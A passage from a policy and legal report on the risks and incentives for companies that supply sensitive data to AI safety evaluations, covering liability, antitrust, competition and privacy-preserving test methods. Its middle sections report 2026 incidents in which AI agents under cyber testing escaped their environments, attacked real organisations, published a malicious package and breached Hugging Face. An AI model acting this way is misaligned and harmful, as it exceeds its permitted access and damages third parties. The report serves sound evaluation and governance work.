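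Drug companies also work with universities, contract laboratories and other drug companies, usually under agreements that limit the use of shared data to a particular project. A large archive could include results from dozens of partners. Asking each one for permission might take more effort than the contribution is worth, so it would be easier to start with data the company produced alone.

Individual experts can face similar legal risks, because many scientists have signed confidentiality agreements with their employers. They can generally use their skills elsewhere, but not an employer's unpublished results, and an expert writing a test question may find it hard to tell the two apart.

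Contributors to a US government evaluator also have to consider the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Act already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. OpenAI's Lehane nevertheless asked for an exemption for sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily give to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body. The company apparently wanted more certainty than the existing exemption offers.

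### Losing a trade secret

US federal law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Sharing the secret can destroy this protection, but a confidentiality agreement normally preserves it.

The Supreme Court considered a close parallel in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned health and safety data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had submitted to a federal agency. The Court accepted that such data could be the company's property, but said that a company loses its right if it gives the secret to people who have no duty to protect it. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted while the law allowed the agency to use and disclose it. A data holder should therefore settle the terms before it sends anything.

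Testing an AI model can expose a contributor's secret to several parties. The evaluator may send a question to the model through the developer's servers, the developer may keep a log, and outside graders may see the answer. A confidentiality agreement with the evaluator alone would not cover the developer or the graders. If the question ended up in the model's training data and the model later revealed the secret to the public, the contributor could sue, but winning would not make the information secret again.

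The law on deliberate and careless disclosure is well established, but it is much less clear whether information is still secret once a model has absorbed it and nobody has yet extracted it.

A company can also lose its patent rights by disclosing an invention to someone who has no duty to keep it confidential. In much of the world, an inventor who reveals an invention before applying for a patent can no longer get one. The United States gives inventors a year after disclosure to apply.

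### Negligence

To win a negligence case, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused harm as a result. *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that AI developers could face claims for negligence, defective products and public nuisance. The risk is greatest for developers that ignore the industry's best safety practices. Applying these arguments to a company that only supplied test material would take several further steps.

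A contributor could face legal claims if its data leaks. Suppose a drug company gives hazardous toxicity data to an evaluator without checking its security, and a thief steals the data and uses it to poison someone. The company would struggle to deny knowing the data was dangerous. But the victim would still have to prove that the thief used this data, and courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime. A more likely claim would come from a business partner whose confidential results were in the same files.

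A flawed test could also do harm by making a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a contributor supplies questions with wrong answers, the model gets a low score, and its developer weakens the safeguards. If someone then used the model to cause harm, a victim might try to sue the contributor, who would argue that the developer chose to rely on the score and should have run other tests.

Courts have considered similar risks in cases about product endorsements. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The court reasoned that the publisher had encouraged shoppers to rely on its judgement. A data holder that publicly vouched for a model's safety would be in a similar position, but one that only supplied test questions and said nothing about the result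 would be much harder to sue.

The contributor can ask for a contract in which the evaluator agrees to cover the contributor's losses and states that the contributor makes no promise about the test. Such a contract helps against claims from the evaluator and the AI company, but it can't stop an injured stranger from suing. Such negligence claims against contributors to AI tests are still hypothetical.

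### Records that could become evidence

In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and from outsiders. A data holder that isn't being sued might therefore have to produce files in a lawsuit against an AI company.

A contribution could also become evidence in an unrelated case. Suppose a drug company gives an evaluator an unpublished result showing that a molecule damaged nerves in rats, with a note explaining why the finding is alarming. Years later, patients sue the company over a related drug. The patients' lawyers could have demanded the original result anyway, but by contributing, the company has created a second copy and a frank explanation of the danger. If the company had also shared its own lawyers' advice with the evaluator, it might have lost the right to keep that advice private.

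Evidence of what a company knew can be very damaging. In September 2026 a non-profit group sued OpenAI because its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

A contributor's record of the precautions it took could be its best defence. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. He advises companies to document their risk controls.

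### When a test reaches real companies

Between late July and mid-September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had entered a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, the private evaluator, supplied the test environment in every case. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular described the breaches as a single issue and had told the four companies about it in late July.

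Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a main scenario that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real internet domain. The environment was also connected to the internet by mistake. In a handful of runs, models went outside the simulation and attacked the real domain. Such incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps.

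Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. In four runs, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

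Both companies made mistakes. Irregular built the environment and chose the name. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, didn't tell it which systems were off limits, and ran it without the usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic said that neither company knew the connection was open and that both could have checked more carefully.

Irregular traced the issue to a single scenario, while Anthropic said its three incidents involved three different scenarios. This disagreement could matter in court, because a badly chosen name in one scenario could be an isolated slip, while open internet access in three would suggest that nobody had checked the environments properly.

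The AI companies' public statements could also be used against the supplier. Anthropic called the cause a "misunderstanding" with its partner, which implies shared fault. OpenAI (2026) blamed a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Moon (2026) reports in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Meta attributed its incident to an error by its evaluation partner.

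Models reached the internet in different ways in two other cases that year, and Irregular supplied neither environment.

| Where the models were being tested | Who controlled the environment | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's simulated companies | Irregular | Irregular's environment was open by mistake |
| AISI's cyber ranges | AISI | AISI allowed access to make the test realistic |
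| OpenAI's internal test, before the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | The models broke out using a previously unknown flaw |

In the AISI case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used real outside services in ways AISI had not authorised. The agents' instructions listed several systems as out of scope but did not cover how the agents could use the open internet.

Criminal charges against a supplier look unlikely on the known facts. The main federal hacking law punishes people who knowingly enter a computer without permission. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), former Justice Department official Kiran Raj calls it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the AI companies intended the attacks. But Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, says the department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

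Civil claims are easier to imagine, and the Hugging Face lawsuit may show how courts will treat them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint, which relies on California's computer crime law. The complaint also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

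A supplier that runs a model in its own environment could well count as having used it. A company that only contributed a network design probably would not, though it might still face an ordinary negligence claim. The California law removes one defence, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

The victims may not want to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive said he didn't want to take OpenAI to court, although he thought companies should be held responsible, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？* (2026). For *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any affected organisation was considering legal action, and none of them answered.

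A data holder could make a similar mistake. Suppose the brewing company from the earlier example helps an evaluator copy its control room, and the copy includes the real address of a hops supplier's ordering system. If the evaluator leaves the internet connection open, a model might attack the supplier. The supplier could sue the brewery for not removing the address, the evaluator for leaving the connection open, and the AI company for switching off the safeguards, and a court would have to divide the blame among them.

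The brewery could replace every real name and address before handing over the design. Its contract could make the evaluator responsible for isolating the test and checking it before each run. Irregular now plans to recheck its fictional names continuously, because somebody may register a matching domain after a test is built. It also plans to agree each test's setup with its customers in writing.

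### Antitrust

Several drug companies or security vendors might contribute more together than any one could alone. Since they compete, they would have to consider antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. US courts treat agreements to fix prices or divide customers as automatically illegal, but they usually judge exchanges of information by their likely effect on competition.

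The effect on competition depends on what the companies share and who sees it. Current prices and future product plans are risky because competitors can use them to coordinate. Old test results are much safer, though a list of abandoned molecules could reveal where a company's research is heading. An honest broker can reduce the risk by keeping each company's records from the others. This is a neutral body that holds or processes competitors' confidential data under agreed rules.

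US regulators once gave more specific reassurance. Their guidance for healthcare companies described information exchanges they would not normally challenge, such as surveys that a third party runs using data more than three months old. They withdrew that guidance in 2023 and their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. The law did not change, but companies no longer have a convenient checklist.

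A lawsuit in September 2026 made AI companies more cautious about appearing to cooperate. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, chatbot subscribers claimed that the four companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

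The subscribers will have to show an agreement, since competitors can express similar opinions without making one. Their claim also concerns slower development of a product they pay for, which is quite different from pooling old toxicity results. Data holders would come closer to what the subscribers allege if they jointly refused to help an AI company unless it delayed a model. They would face less legal risk if each decided separately whether to contribute and the evaluator left release decisions to each AI company.

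## What could a contributor lose to competitors, or in reputation, and what does it gain?

A data holder with no legal worries could still have good business reasons to refuse. Contributing might help a competitor or link the company's name to an alarming result, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

### What competitors could learn

A drug company's failures are useful to its competitors. Suppose a company spends three years discovering that a promising family of molecules damages the liver, then gives the results to an evaluator as answers for a toxicity test. A competitor that saw them could abandon its own work on similar molecules, and might also guess which disease the company was trying to treat. Such dead ends are expensive. *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* (刘, 2026) cites a Deloitte study of 20 large drug companies that put the average cost of taking a drug from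 discovery to market at $2.67 billion in 2025. The company could limit its loss by choosing results from a field it left years ago.

Security companies have similar worries about their methods. In *Sharing Is Caring*, Jesus, Bains and Chang reviewed about 100 publications to find out why organisations withhold threat intelligence. Companies will share simple indicators, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, but are more reluctant to share complex defence strategies that might help a competitor. An evaluator would learn more from the strategies, because a list of file fingerprints reveals little about whether a model could carry out an attack.

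Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which security companies exchange information. In *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, Daniel (2025) argues that a company's advantage comes mainly from its analysis and actions, and much less from its raw data. He wants companies to join his organisation, and he gives no figures. His argument is less reassuring for a company that contributes to an evaluation, because evaluators often ask for such analysis. It hardly applies to drug companies, where one measurement can take months of work.

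Jesus and colleagues also think companies exaggerate the danger of leaking secrets. They examined about a million threat reports that organisations had posted on MISP, a popular open platform, between 2014 and 2022. Only 0.1% of the information was potentially confidential. But the organisations had already decided what was safe to post, so the figure mostly measures how careful they were. It can't show what would happen if they posted what they now withhold.

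Companies have occasionally complained about leaks. In January 2003 the security firm NGSS claimed that CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems, had passed on details of software flaws that NGSS had reported in confidence. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reports that NGSS believed the details had reached potential competitors and cut its ties with CERT. Around the same time, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

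### When the AI company is also a competitor

Drug companies now have to consider whether their data would strengthen the AI company as a competitor. Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, and by the following July it had bought two small biotechnology companies, Coefficient Bio and Mithril Medicine, according to Ellis-Taitt (2026) in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*. Anthropic's own biology laboratory became public knowledge in September (Reuters, *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic announced its own drug discovery programmes, some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026).

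Other AI companies are moving the same way. In October 2026, OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, which makes software for coordinating drug projects. Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a leading AI company to buy an entire pharmaceutical company in 2027.

The big AI companies have plenty of computing power but few experimental results of their own. A source at XtalPi, a company that uses AI to develop drugs, told 刘 that they lack high-quality, non-public experimental data. XtalPi has an interest in saying this, because it competes with them and has data and laboratories to offer. If the source is right, a drug company's toxicity archive is the kind of data an AI company would most want.

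The most obvious way to misuse a contribution would be to train a model on the test questions and answers. A few hundred results would teach a model far less than a complete archive would. Training on them would also ruin the test, so an AI company that wants an accurate measure of danger has a reason to keep them out of its training data, but only until it retires the test.

An AI company could also benefit without training on the answers, by running the test on several versions of a model and developing the one that scored best. A test of whether a model can predict toxicity also measures whether it would be useful for designing medicines, so the drug company would have given a potential competitor a way to measure its own progress. A contract could forbid using the test this way, but the drug company would find it hard to check compliance. The risk is smaller if a government or independent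 evaluator runs the test and tells the AI company only whether the model has crossed a danger threshold.

The prospect of competition hasn't stopped drug companies from buying AI. Anthropic says in its share prospectus that it works with nine of the ten largest pharmaceutical groups (pharmaphorum, *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc*, 2026). Each had paid it at least $100,000 over the previous year. Novo, which makes weight-loss drugs, hopes AI will help it win back lost market share (Ruberry, *Novo to partner with Anthropic on drug discovery efforts*, 2026).

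Some customers already let Claude process their confidential data. A Bristol Myers Squibb executive said the company uses it to analyse proprietary data when planning clinical trials, as 龙 reports in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. Customers can do this without letting the developer train on the data, and commercial contracts often forbid such training. They also benefit directly. Enveda, another partner, cut the time its staff spent checking 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents from more than 25 hours to less than three. A company that contributes to a dangerous capability evaluation can't expect such a direct benefit.

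### What could happen to its reputation

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking data holders why they stay out of AI evaluations, or a study of what happened to contributors' share prices. The reputational risks are plausible, but most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity and is more than twenty years old.

In a 2002 report that Gal-Or and Ghose cite, IT executives worried more that online break-ins would hurt customers' confidence than about the direct financial losses. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites research showing that some publicly announced break-ins caused statistically significant falls in a company's market value. But those investors had learned of a successful attack on the company. They would not learn that from news that a company had helped to test an AI model, so its share price might not react.

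Gordon and colleagues also mention a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), an industry body through which companies exchange security information. The figures don't show why companies kept quiet. Some may have feared embarrassment, and others may have seen no point in reporting.

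A data holder might also worry that people will associate it with dangerous material. A large drug company would reveal little by contributing toxicity results, because drug companies are widely known to measure toxicity. A small laboratory whose work with an unusual pathogen was not public would reveal much more. It might have to answer questions from neighbours and investors, and thieves might target it.

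Fisher (2003) describes a theoretical model by two Harvard researchers in which companies that share data about attacks become less attractive targets. An attacker who finds a way into one company often hopes to use it again elsewhere, and a warning from the victim spoils that plan. The warning wouldn't protect a laboratory from a thief who wanted the hazardous data itself. Jesus and colleagues point out that attackers can also read shared threat intelligence to learn about a target. Whether contributing to an AI evaluation would attract more attackers is still unknown.

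A contributor's reputation could also suffer if a test went wrong. After the 2026 break-ins at real organisations, a headline described Irregular as the "firm behind AI hacking incidents". A company that had only written questions, and not built the test environment, would probably get less blame.

Even a test that worked perfectly could harm a contributor's reputation. If a drug company's data helped show that a model was good at predicting which molecules are poisonous, a newspaper might report the company's involvement, and readers might mistakenly conclude that the data had made the model dangerous. The evaluator could leave the company's name out of its report, but then the company would get no credit for helping.

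### What a contributor gains

The nine large drug companies that buy Anthropic's models would benefit if better tests made those models safer, and so would everyone else. A company would get this benefit whether or not it contributed.

Biologists might also get fewer of the wrongful refusals that LatchBio complained about, because better tests could help a developer define dangerous requests more narrowly. However, a drug company may already have an easier solution in Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets trusted organisations use its strongest models with looser safety restrictions for legitimate biology. A company that qualifies has less reason to care how the models respond to everyone else.

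Other gains could go to contributors alone. An evaluator might tell a security vendor what a new model can do before its public release, which would give the vendor some time to prepare its customers. Daniel argues that sharing also lets companies compare their conclusions with those of their peers and get to know one another before a crisis. That is reasonable for regular exchanges between security companies, but a data holder would get neither benefit if it sent an evaluator fifty questions and heard nothing back.

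A contributor can also influence what evaluators measure, as CrowdStrike hopes to do. This influence is most valuable to a company that sells its own AI products, because the company could favour tests on which those products do well. Evaluators would need to watch for this.

Finally, contributing might improve a company's standing with a government whose contracts or licences it needs. Nobody has shown that contributors to AI evaluations get better treatment, and a regulator would be wrong to promise it, but some managers may still contribute in the hope of goodwill.

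### A simple model of the decision

A company that weighs these gains and losses in money would contribute if:

**sV + r > c + k + pL**

The left side is what the company gains and the right side is what it expects to lose. The figures below are invented to show how the model works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Total benefit to society from the contribution | $50 million |
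| s | The company's share of that benefit | 2% |
| r | Any reward that only contributors get | $0 |
| c | Cost of preparing the contribution | $0.3 million |
| k | Loss to competitors, including any damage to reputation | $0.5 million |
| p | Chance of a successful legal claim | 1% |
| L | Size of that claim | $100 million |

The company's share of the $50 million benefit is 2%, or $1 million. It expects to spend $0.3 million on preparation and to lose $0.5 million to competitors and $1 million in legal claims, a total of $1.8 million. So it declines, although society would gain far more than the contribution costs. The social cost may be lower than $1.8 million, because competitors gain some of what the company loses to them.

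| Change | Company's gain | Company's expected loss | Does it contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 million | $1.8 million | No |
| Halve the chance of a claim | $1.0 million | $1.3 million | No |
| Add a $0.5 million reward | $1.5 million | $1.8 million | No |
| Do both | $1.5 million | $1.3 million | Yes |
| Remove all legal risk | $1.0 million | $0.8 million | Yes |

Halving the legal risk and paying the reward are enough together here, but neither is enough alone. This result depends on the guesses used. If V were $100 million, the company's share would be $2 million, and it would contribute without any help. Nobody knows how much harm one set of test questions would prevent, and the chance of a legal claim is nearly as uncertain.

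The model also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million. A huge company might see it that way, but a small biotechnology company might refuse to contribute if a $100 million claim would bankrupt it, even if the expected gain were slightly larger than the expected loss.

Smaller contributions are much easier to justify. Suppose the company lends two scientists to grade a model's answers, at a cost of $0.1 million. The company reveals nothing to competitors, and the chance of a $100 million claim falls to 0.1%. The expected loss is then $0.2 million, so with the same 2% share the company would contribute if the total benefit exceeded $10 million. This fits the public record, in which data holders have lent experts more readily than they have released private data.

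### Why each company might wait for another

So far the example has assumed that only one company can help. Suppose instead that a competitor has equally good data, and that a new law has removed all legal risk. If either company contributes, both gain $1 million, but the contributor loses $0.8 million. A company that contributes is therefore $0.2 million better off than if neither did. But if its competitor contributes first, it gains the full $1 million without losing anything. Benefiting from others' contributions without making one is called free riding. If both companies wait for the other to contribute, the evaluator gets no data.

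A reward gives data holders a reason to contribute only if they can't get it without contributing. Early access to test results could be limited to contributors, but non-contributors would also benefit from a safer public model.

Gordon and colleagues analysed free riding in cybersecurity by modelling two companies that each decide how much to spend on security. Each company loses a fixed amount if an attacker breaks in, and tries to minimise its spending plus its expected losses. When one company shares what it has learned, its partner becomes safer too.

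In the simplest version, shared knowledge directly replaces a company's own spending. Suppose two companies would each spend $10 million alone, and each now shares half of what it learns. Each can cut its spending to about $6.7 million and stay exactly as safe as before, because the knowledge it gets from the other is worth the remaining $3.3 million.

In the general version, each company's total expected cost still falls, but its security can rise or fall. In one of the paper's examples, a company that receives shared information cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a break-in rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company accepts the extra risk because it saves more than it expects to lose.

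These savings depend on somebody enforcing the agreement. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if each company can choose how much to share, neither shares anything. When one company shares more, its partner needs to spend less on security and so has less knowledge to offer in return. Each company also spends too little from society's point of view, because it ignores the benefit to its partner. The drug company in the worked example above similarly counts only 2% of the total benefit.

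Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out any profit a company makes when an attacker breaks into its competitor. The companies in their model therefore have no competitive reason to refuse to share, but they still refuse. Removing the competitive loss wouldn't persuade the drug company in the original example either, since it would still expect to lose $1.3 million and gain only $1 million.

The paper's remedy is to charge each company for its partner's actual losses and pay each company a fixed subsidy. Each company then has a reason to protect its partner as well as itself, and if everyone behaves as intended, the expected charges and subsidies cancel out. But the organisation running the scheme would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects each company's risk. An AI evaluator could not do this, because nobody can count the attacks that a better test prevented.

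Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion with a model that includes customers. In it, two competing companies first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. A company that shares can lose customers if news of its break-ins leaks. But sharing can also make customers more confident in the whole industry, which increases demand for both companies' products. If sharing does raise confidence, the companies share some of their information but never all of it; otherwise they share none.

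They also found that fiercer competition can encourage sharing. When a company shares information, its competitor's product becomes more attractive, so the competitor can charge more, which lets the first company raise its own price. Avoiding a price war matters most when customers can easily switch between the products, so companies in such markets share more. Larger companies also share more, because the benefit applies to more sales.

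Sharing becomes less attractive, however, if the information reduces a competitor's cost for every unit it sells, because the competitor may then cut its prices. Even in the favourable case, companies acting separately share less than would maximise their combined profits. Society would benefit from sharing beyond that profit-maximising level, because customers gain too.

Both papers are theoretical, and Gal-Or and Ghose, like Gordon and colleagues, called for studies of how companies actually behave. The models in both papers leave out legal claims and describe companies that exchange information with each other, whereas a contributor to an AI evaluation gives its information to an evaluator and may get none back from its competitors.

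The more hopeful model fits security vendors best, since their customers may value a company that helps to test AI. A drug company would get little of the extra demand that Gal-Or and Ghose's result depends on, and might be closer to their exception. If its toxicity data improved an AI model that every drug company can buy, it would help reduce its competitors' costs.

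## Can a model be tested on sensitive data without the data being handed over?

Many of a contributor's possible losses happen only if someone else gets a copy of its data. Suppose an evaluator could run a test without a copy, and this removed the $0.5 million competitive loss in the worked example and halved the legal risk. The drug company's expected loss would fall from $1.8 million to $0.8 million. It expects to gain $1 million, so it would contribute as long as the protection cost it less than $0.2 million.

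### What a copy puts at risk

A realistic test can itself be an information hazard. Anyone who steals expert questions and answers about a dangerous pathogen gets a short reference work that specialists have already checked. Even a question without its answer can be an attention hazard, meaning it draws people towards a danger they had not considered. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) cites an article about al-Qaeda's computer files, in which the group wrote that it took up biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make.

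Each extra copy of the test gives thieves another target. If five organisations hold the test and each has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10%. A leak also contaminates the test, because models may then be trained on it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence that about half had been trained on leaked benchmark data.

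Evaluators normally send their questions to the AI company's servers and rely on its promise not to keep them. Even a company that intends to keep this promise can break it by accident, for example if an engineer copies the wrong log into a training set. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the alternative was for the company to hand over its model.

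### Sorting data and results by risk

Precautions cost money, so a data holder needs a way to decide which data requires them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), which sort data about viruses by the dangerous capability an AI model could gain from training on it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
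|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, with logs of who used what |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses cross between species, persist or escape detection | Verified identity and hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
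| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Advance screening of users and the strictest monitoring |

The levels are based on early evidence that the choice of training data matters. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi from its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on human viruses, it improved, even on viruses they had left out of that training. Jassi Pannu, another co-author, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but nobody should post it where downloads are untraceable (Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*).

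The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that nobody can identify in advance which data points would give a model a risky ability without affecting related useful ones, so the main option is to withhold large amounts of data. Bloomfield and colleagues also call their categories preliminary and want the rules to apply only to newly created data.

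The levels are a useful but incomplete guide to precautions for a contributor to evaluations. They were designed for large training datasets, whereas a human thief might need only one test item. They also don't cover chemicals, so a drug company's toxicity archive has no level.

The Frontier Model Forum has a separate scheme for what evaluators should reveal after a biological test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information into three tiers:

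- Tier 1 is public. It includes the research question, the general method, the main findings and, for a benchmark, one example question with hazardous details removed.
- Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies and other AI developers. It includes full descriptions of the threats considered and detailed methods.
- Tier 3 is for those directly responsible for managing the risk. It includes specific weaknesses in a model and private datasets.

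The tier that information belongs in can depend on the evaluation's results. An evaluator might name the tested model in an ordinary report, but keep the name private if the model turned out to be easy to exploit. A data holder's material would normally belong in Tier 3, but a footnote suggests that evaluators might sometimes share proprietary test data through trusted networks. A contributor who objects to this should rule it out in its contract.

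Both schemes limit who receives information, but an evaluator still needs the data to run the test. The methods below try to change that.

| Method | What the AI company sees | What the data holder has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing on the AI company's servers | The questions and the model's answers | The company's promise not to keep them |
| Running the model at the data holder's site | A score | Its own security |
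| Harmless substitutes | The substitutes | That they measure the same skill |
| Release through a custodian | Only what the custodian approves | The custodian and every approved recipient |
| Secure enclave | Only what both sides agree to release | The chip makers, the host and the software |
| Encrypted joint computation | Only what both sides agree to release | That the other participants will not collude |
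| Hashed answers | The questions and scrambled answers | That nobody can guess the answers |

### Bringing the model to the data holder

A data holder can run the model on its own computers and report only the score. This is easy with an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A drug company could download one, disconnect the computer from the internet and test the model on its toxicity records without asking anyone's permission. The public would have to trust the company to report the result honestly.

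The main cost is hardware. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a test of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight high-end graphics processors (GPUs). A large drug company could afford these, but a small laboratory might have to rent them from a cloud provider, which would then hold its data.

Medicine already has working versions of this approach. MedPerf, a platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, lets hospitals test medical AI models on patient data that never leaves the hospital. Health researchers in England send their analysis code to OpenSAFELY and receive only results that have passed a check. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which outside researchers studied viewing data from the video platform Dailymotion without seeing the data.

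Closed models are harder because the AI company has to let the model's weights leave its servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that governments increasingly treat the theft of weights as a national security problem. A drug company's computer room may be well protected against thieves who want drug data but not against a foreign intelligence service that wants a frontier model. Evaluators also often need a version without safeguards to measure what a model can really do, and a thief could misuse that version immediately.

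AI companies have therefore sent models only to unusually secure or official places. The NNSA tested Claude in a top-secret cloud. NIST, the US standards agency, takes models that developers volunteer and tests them on unseen data inside a closed environment, which its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier company's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

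A neutral third party could hold both the model and the test, run the evaluation, and then delete everything. It would need excellent security, because the two most valuable things in the arrangement would be on the same machines. Both sides would also have to believe that it had deleted them.

### Harmless substitutes

Evaluators can also look for a harmless task that requires the same skills as a hazardous one and test the model on that instead. For example, they might replace a question about growing a dangerous virus with one about growing a harmless relative whose cultures fail for similar reasons. Active Site's uplift study used laboratory tasks of this kind.

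Substitutes need no special hardware, and the evaluator can share them fairly freely. The data holder contributes by saying which substitute is realistic. To check the choice, its specialists could write 30 matched pairs of questions, one hazardous and one harmless, keep the hazardous questions in-house, and test several open-weight models on both sets. If the models' scores and rankings were similar on both, the harmless set could go to the evaluator. If models did much better on the harmless set, perhaps because more had been published about the harmless virus, scores on it would overstate the danger.

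The method works best when the danger lies in a general skill, such as working out why an experiment failed, and badly when it lies in a particular fact. How well a model predicts which molecules dissolve in water reveals little about how well it predicts which ones stop the heart.

### Release through a custodian

A custodian holds sensitive files for their owner and decides who may have which parts. The best-known recent example comes from research on DNA-synthesis screening, the checks that DNA suppliers run on customers' orders. In 2023, Microsoft researchers discovered that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the screening software no longer reliably recognised them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they spent two years working confidentially on the problem with other organisations. They did the work on computers, so it did not show that the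 redesigned proteins would be toxic.

*Science* published the study in October 2025, but the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the files into tiers by how hazardous they are. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and what they want to do. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement before they receive any files.

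The public can read the paper, an approved researcher can see the files in the relevant tier, and IBBIS can see everything. The owner has to trust IBBIS's judgement and the security of every approved recipient, because recipients get copies of the files. But the arrangement reduces the number of copies and saves the owner from judging each request, which a drug company would not have the staff or desire to do.

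IBBIS set up this system so scientists could check and extend a published study, not so evaluators could test AI models. Evaluators could use a similar system, but requests would probably have to be reviewed faster than usual. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, while evaluators may have only days to test a new model.

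Approving people in advance would be faster. All of Us, a large NIH health-data programme, does this by having a researcher's institution sign an agreement and the researcher take training and pass an exam. The researcher can then start new projects without another review, as long as they post a public description of each one. The National Academies report that 1,038 institutions had signed by December 2024. Researchers work on the data inside the programme's system and can't remove individual records or models they have trained there. A custodian for AI tests could approve a few evaluators in the same way, although a public description of each test might be an attention hazard.

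### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation without letting the machine's operator read the data or code inside. A data holder could send its test to an enclave, and an AI company could send its model to the same one. Each would learn only what both had agreed to release.

The protection begins in the factory, where the chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it. A test would then go roughly as follows:

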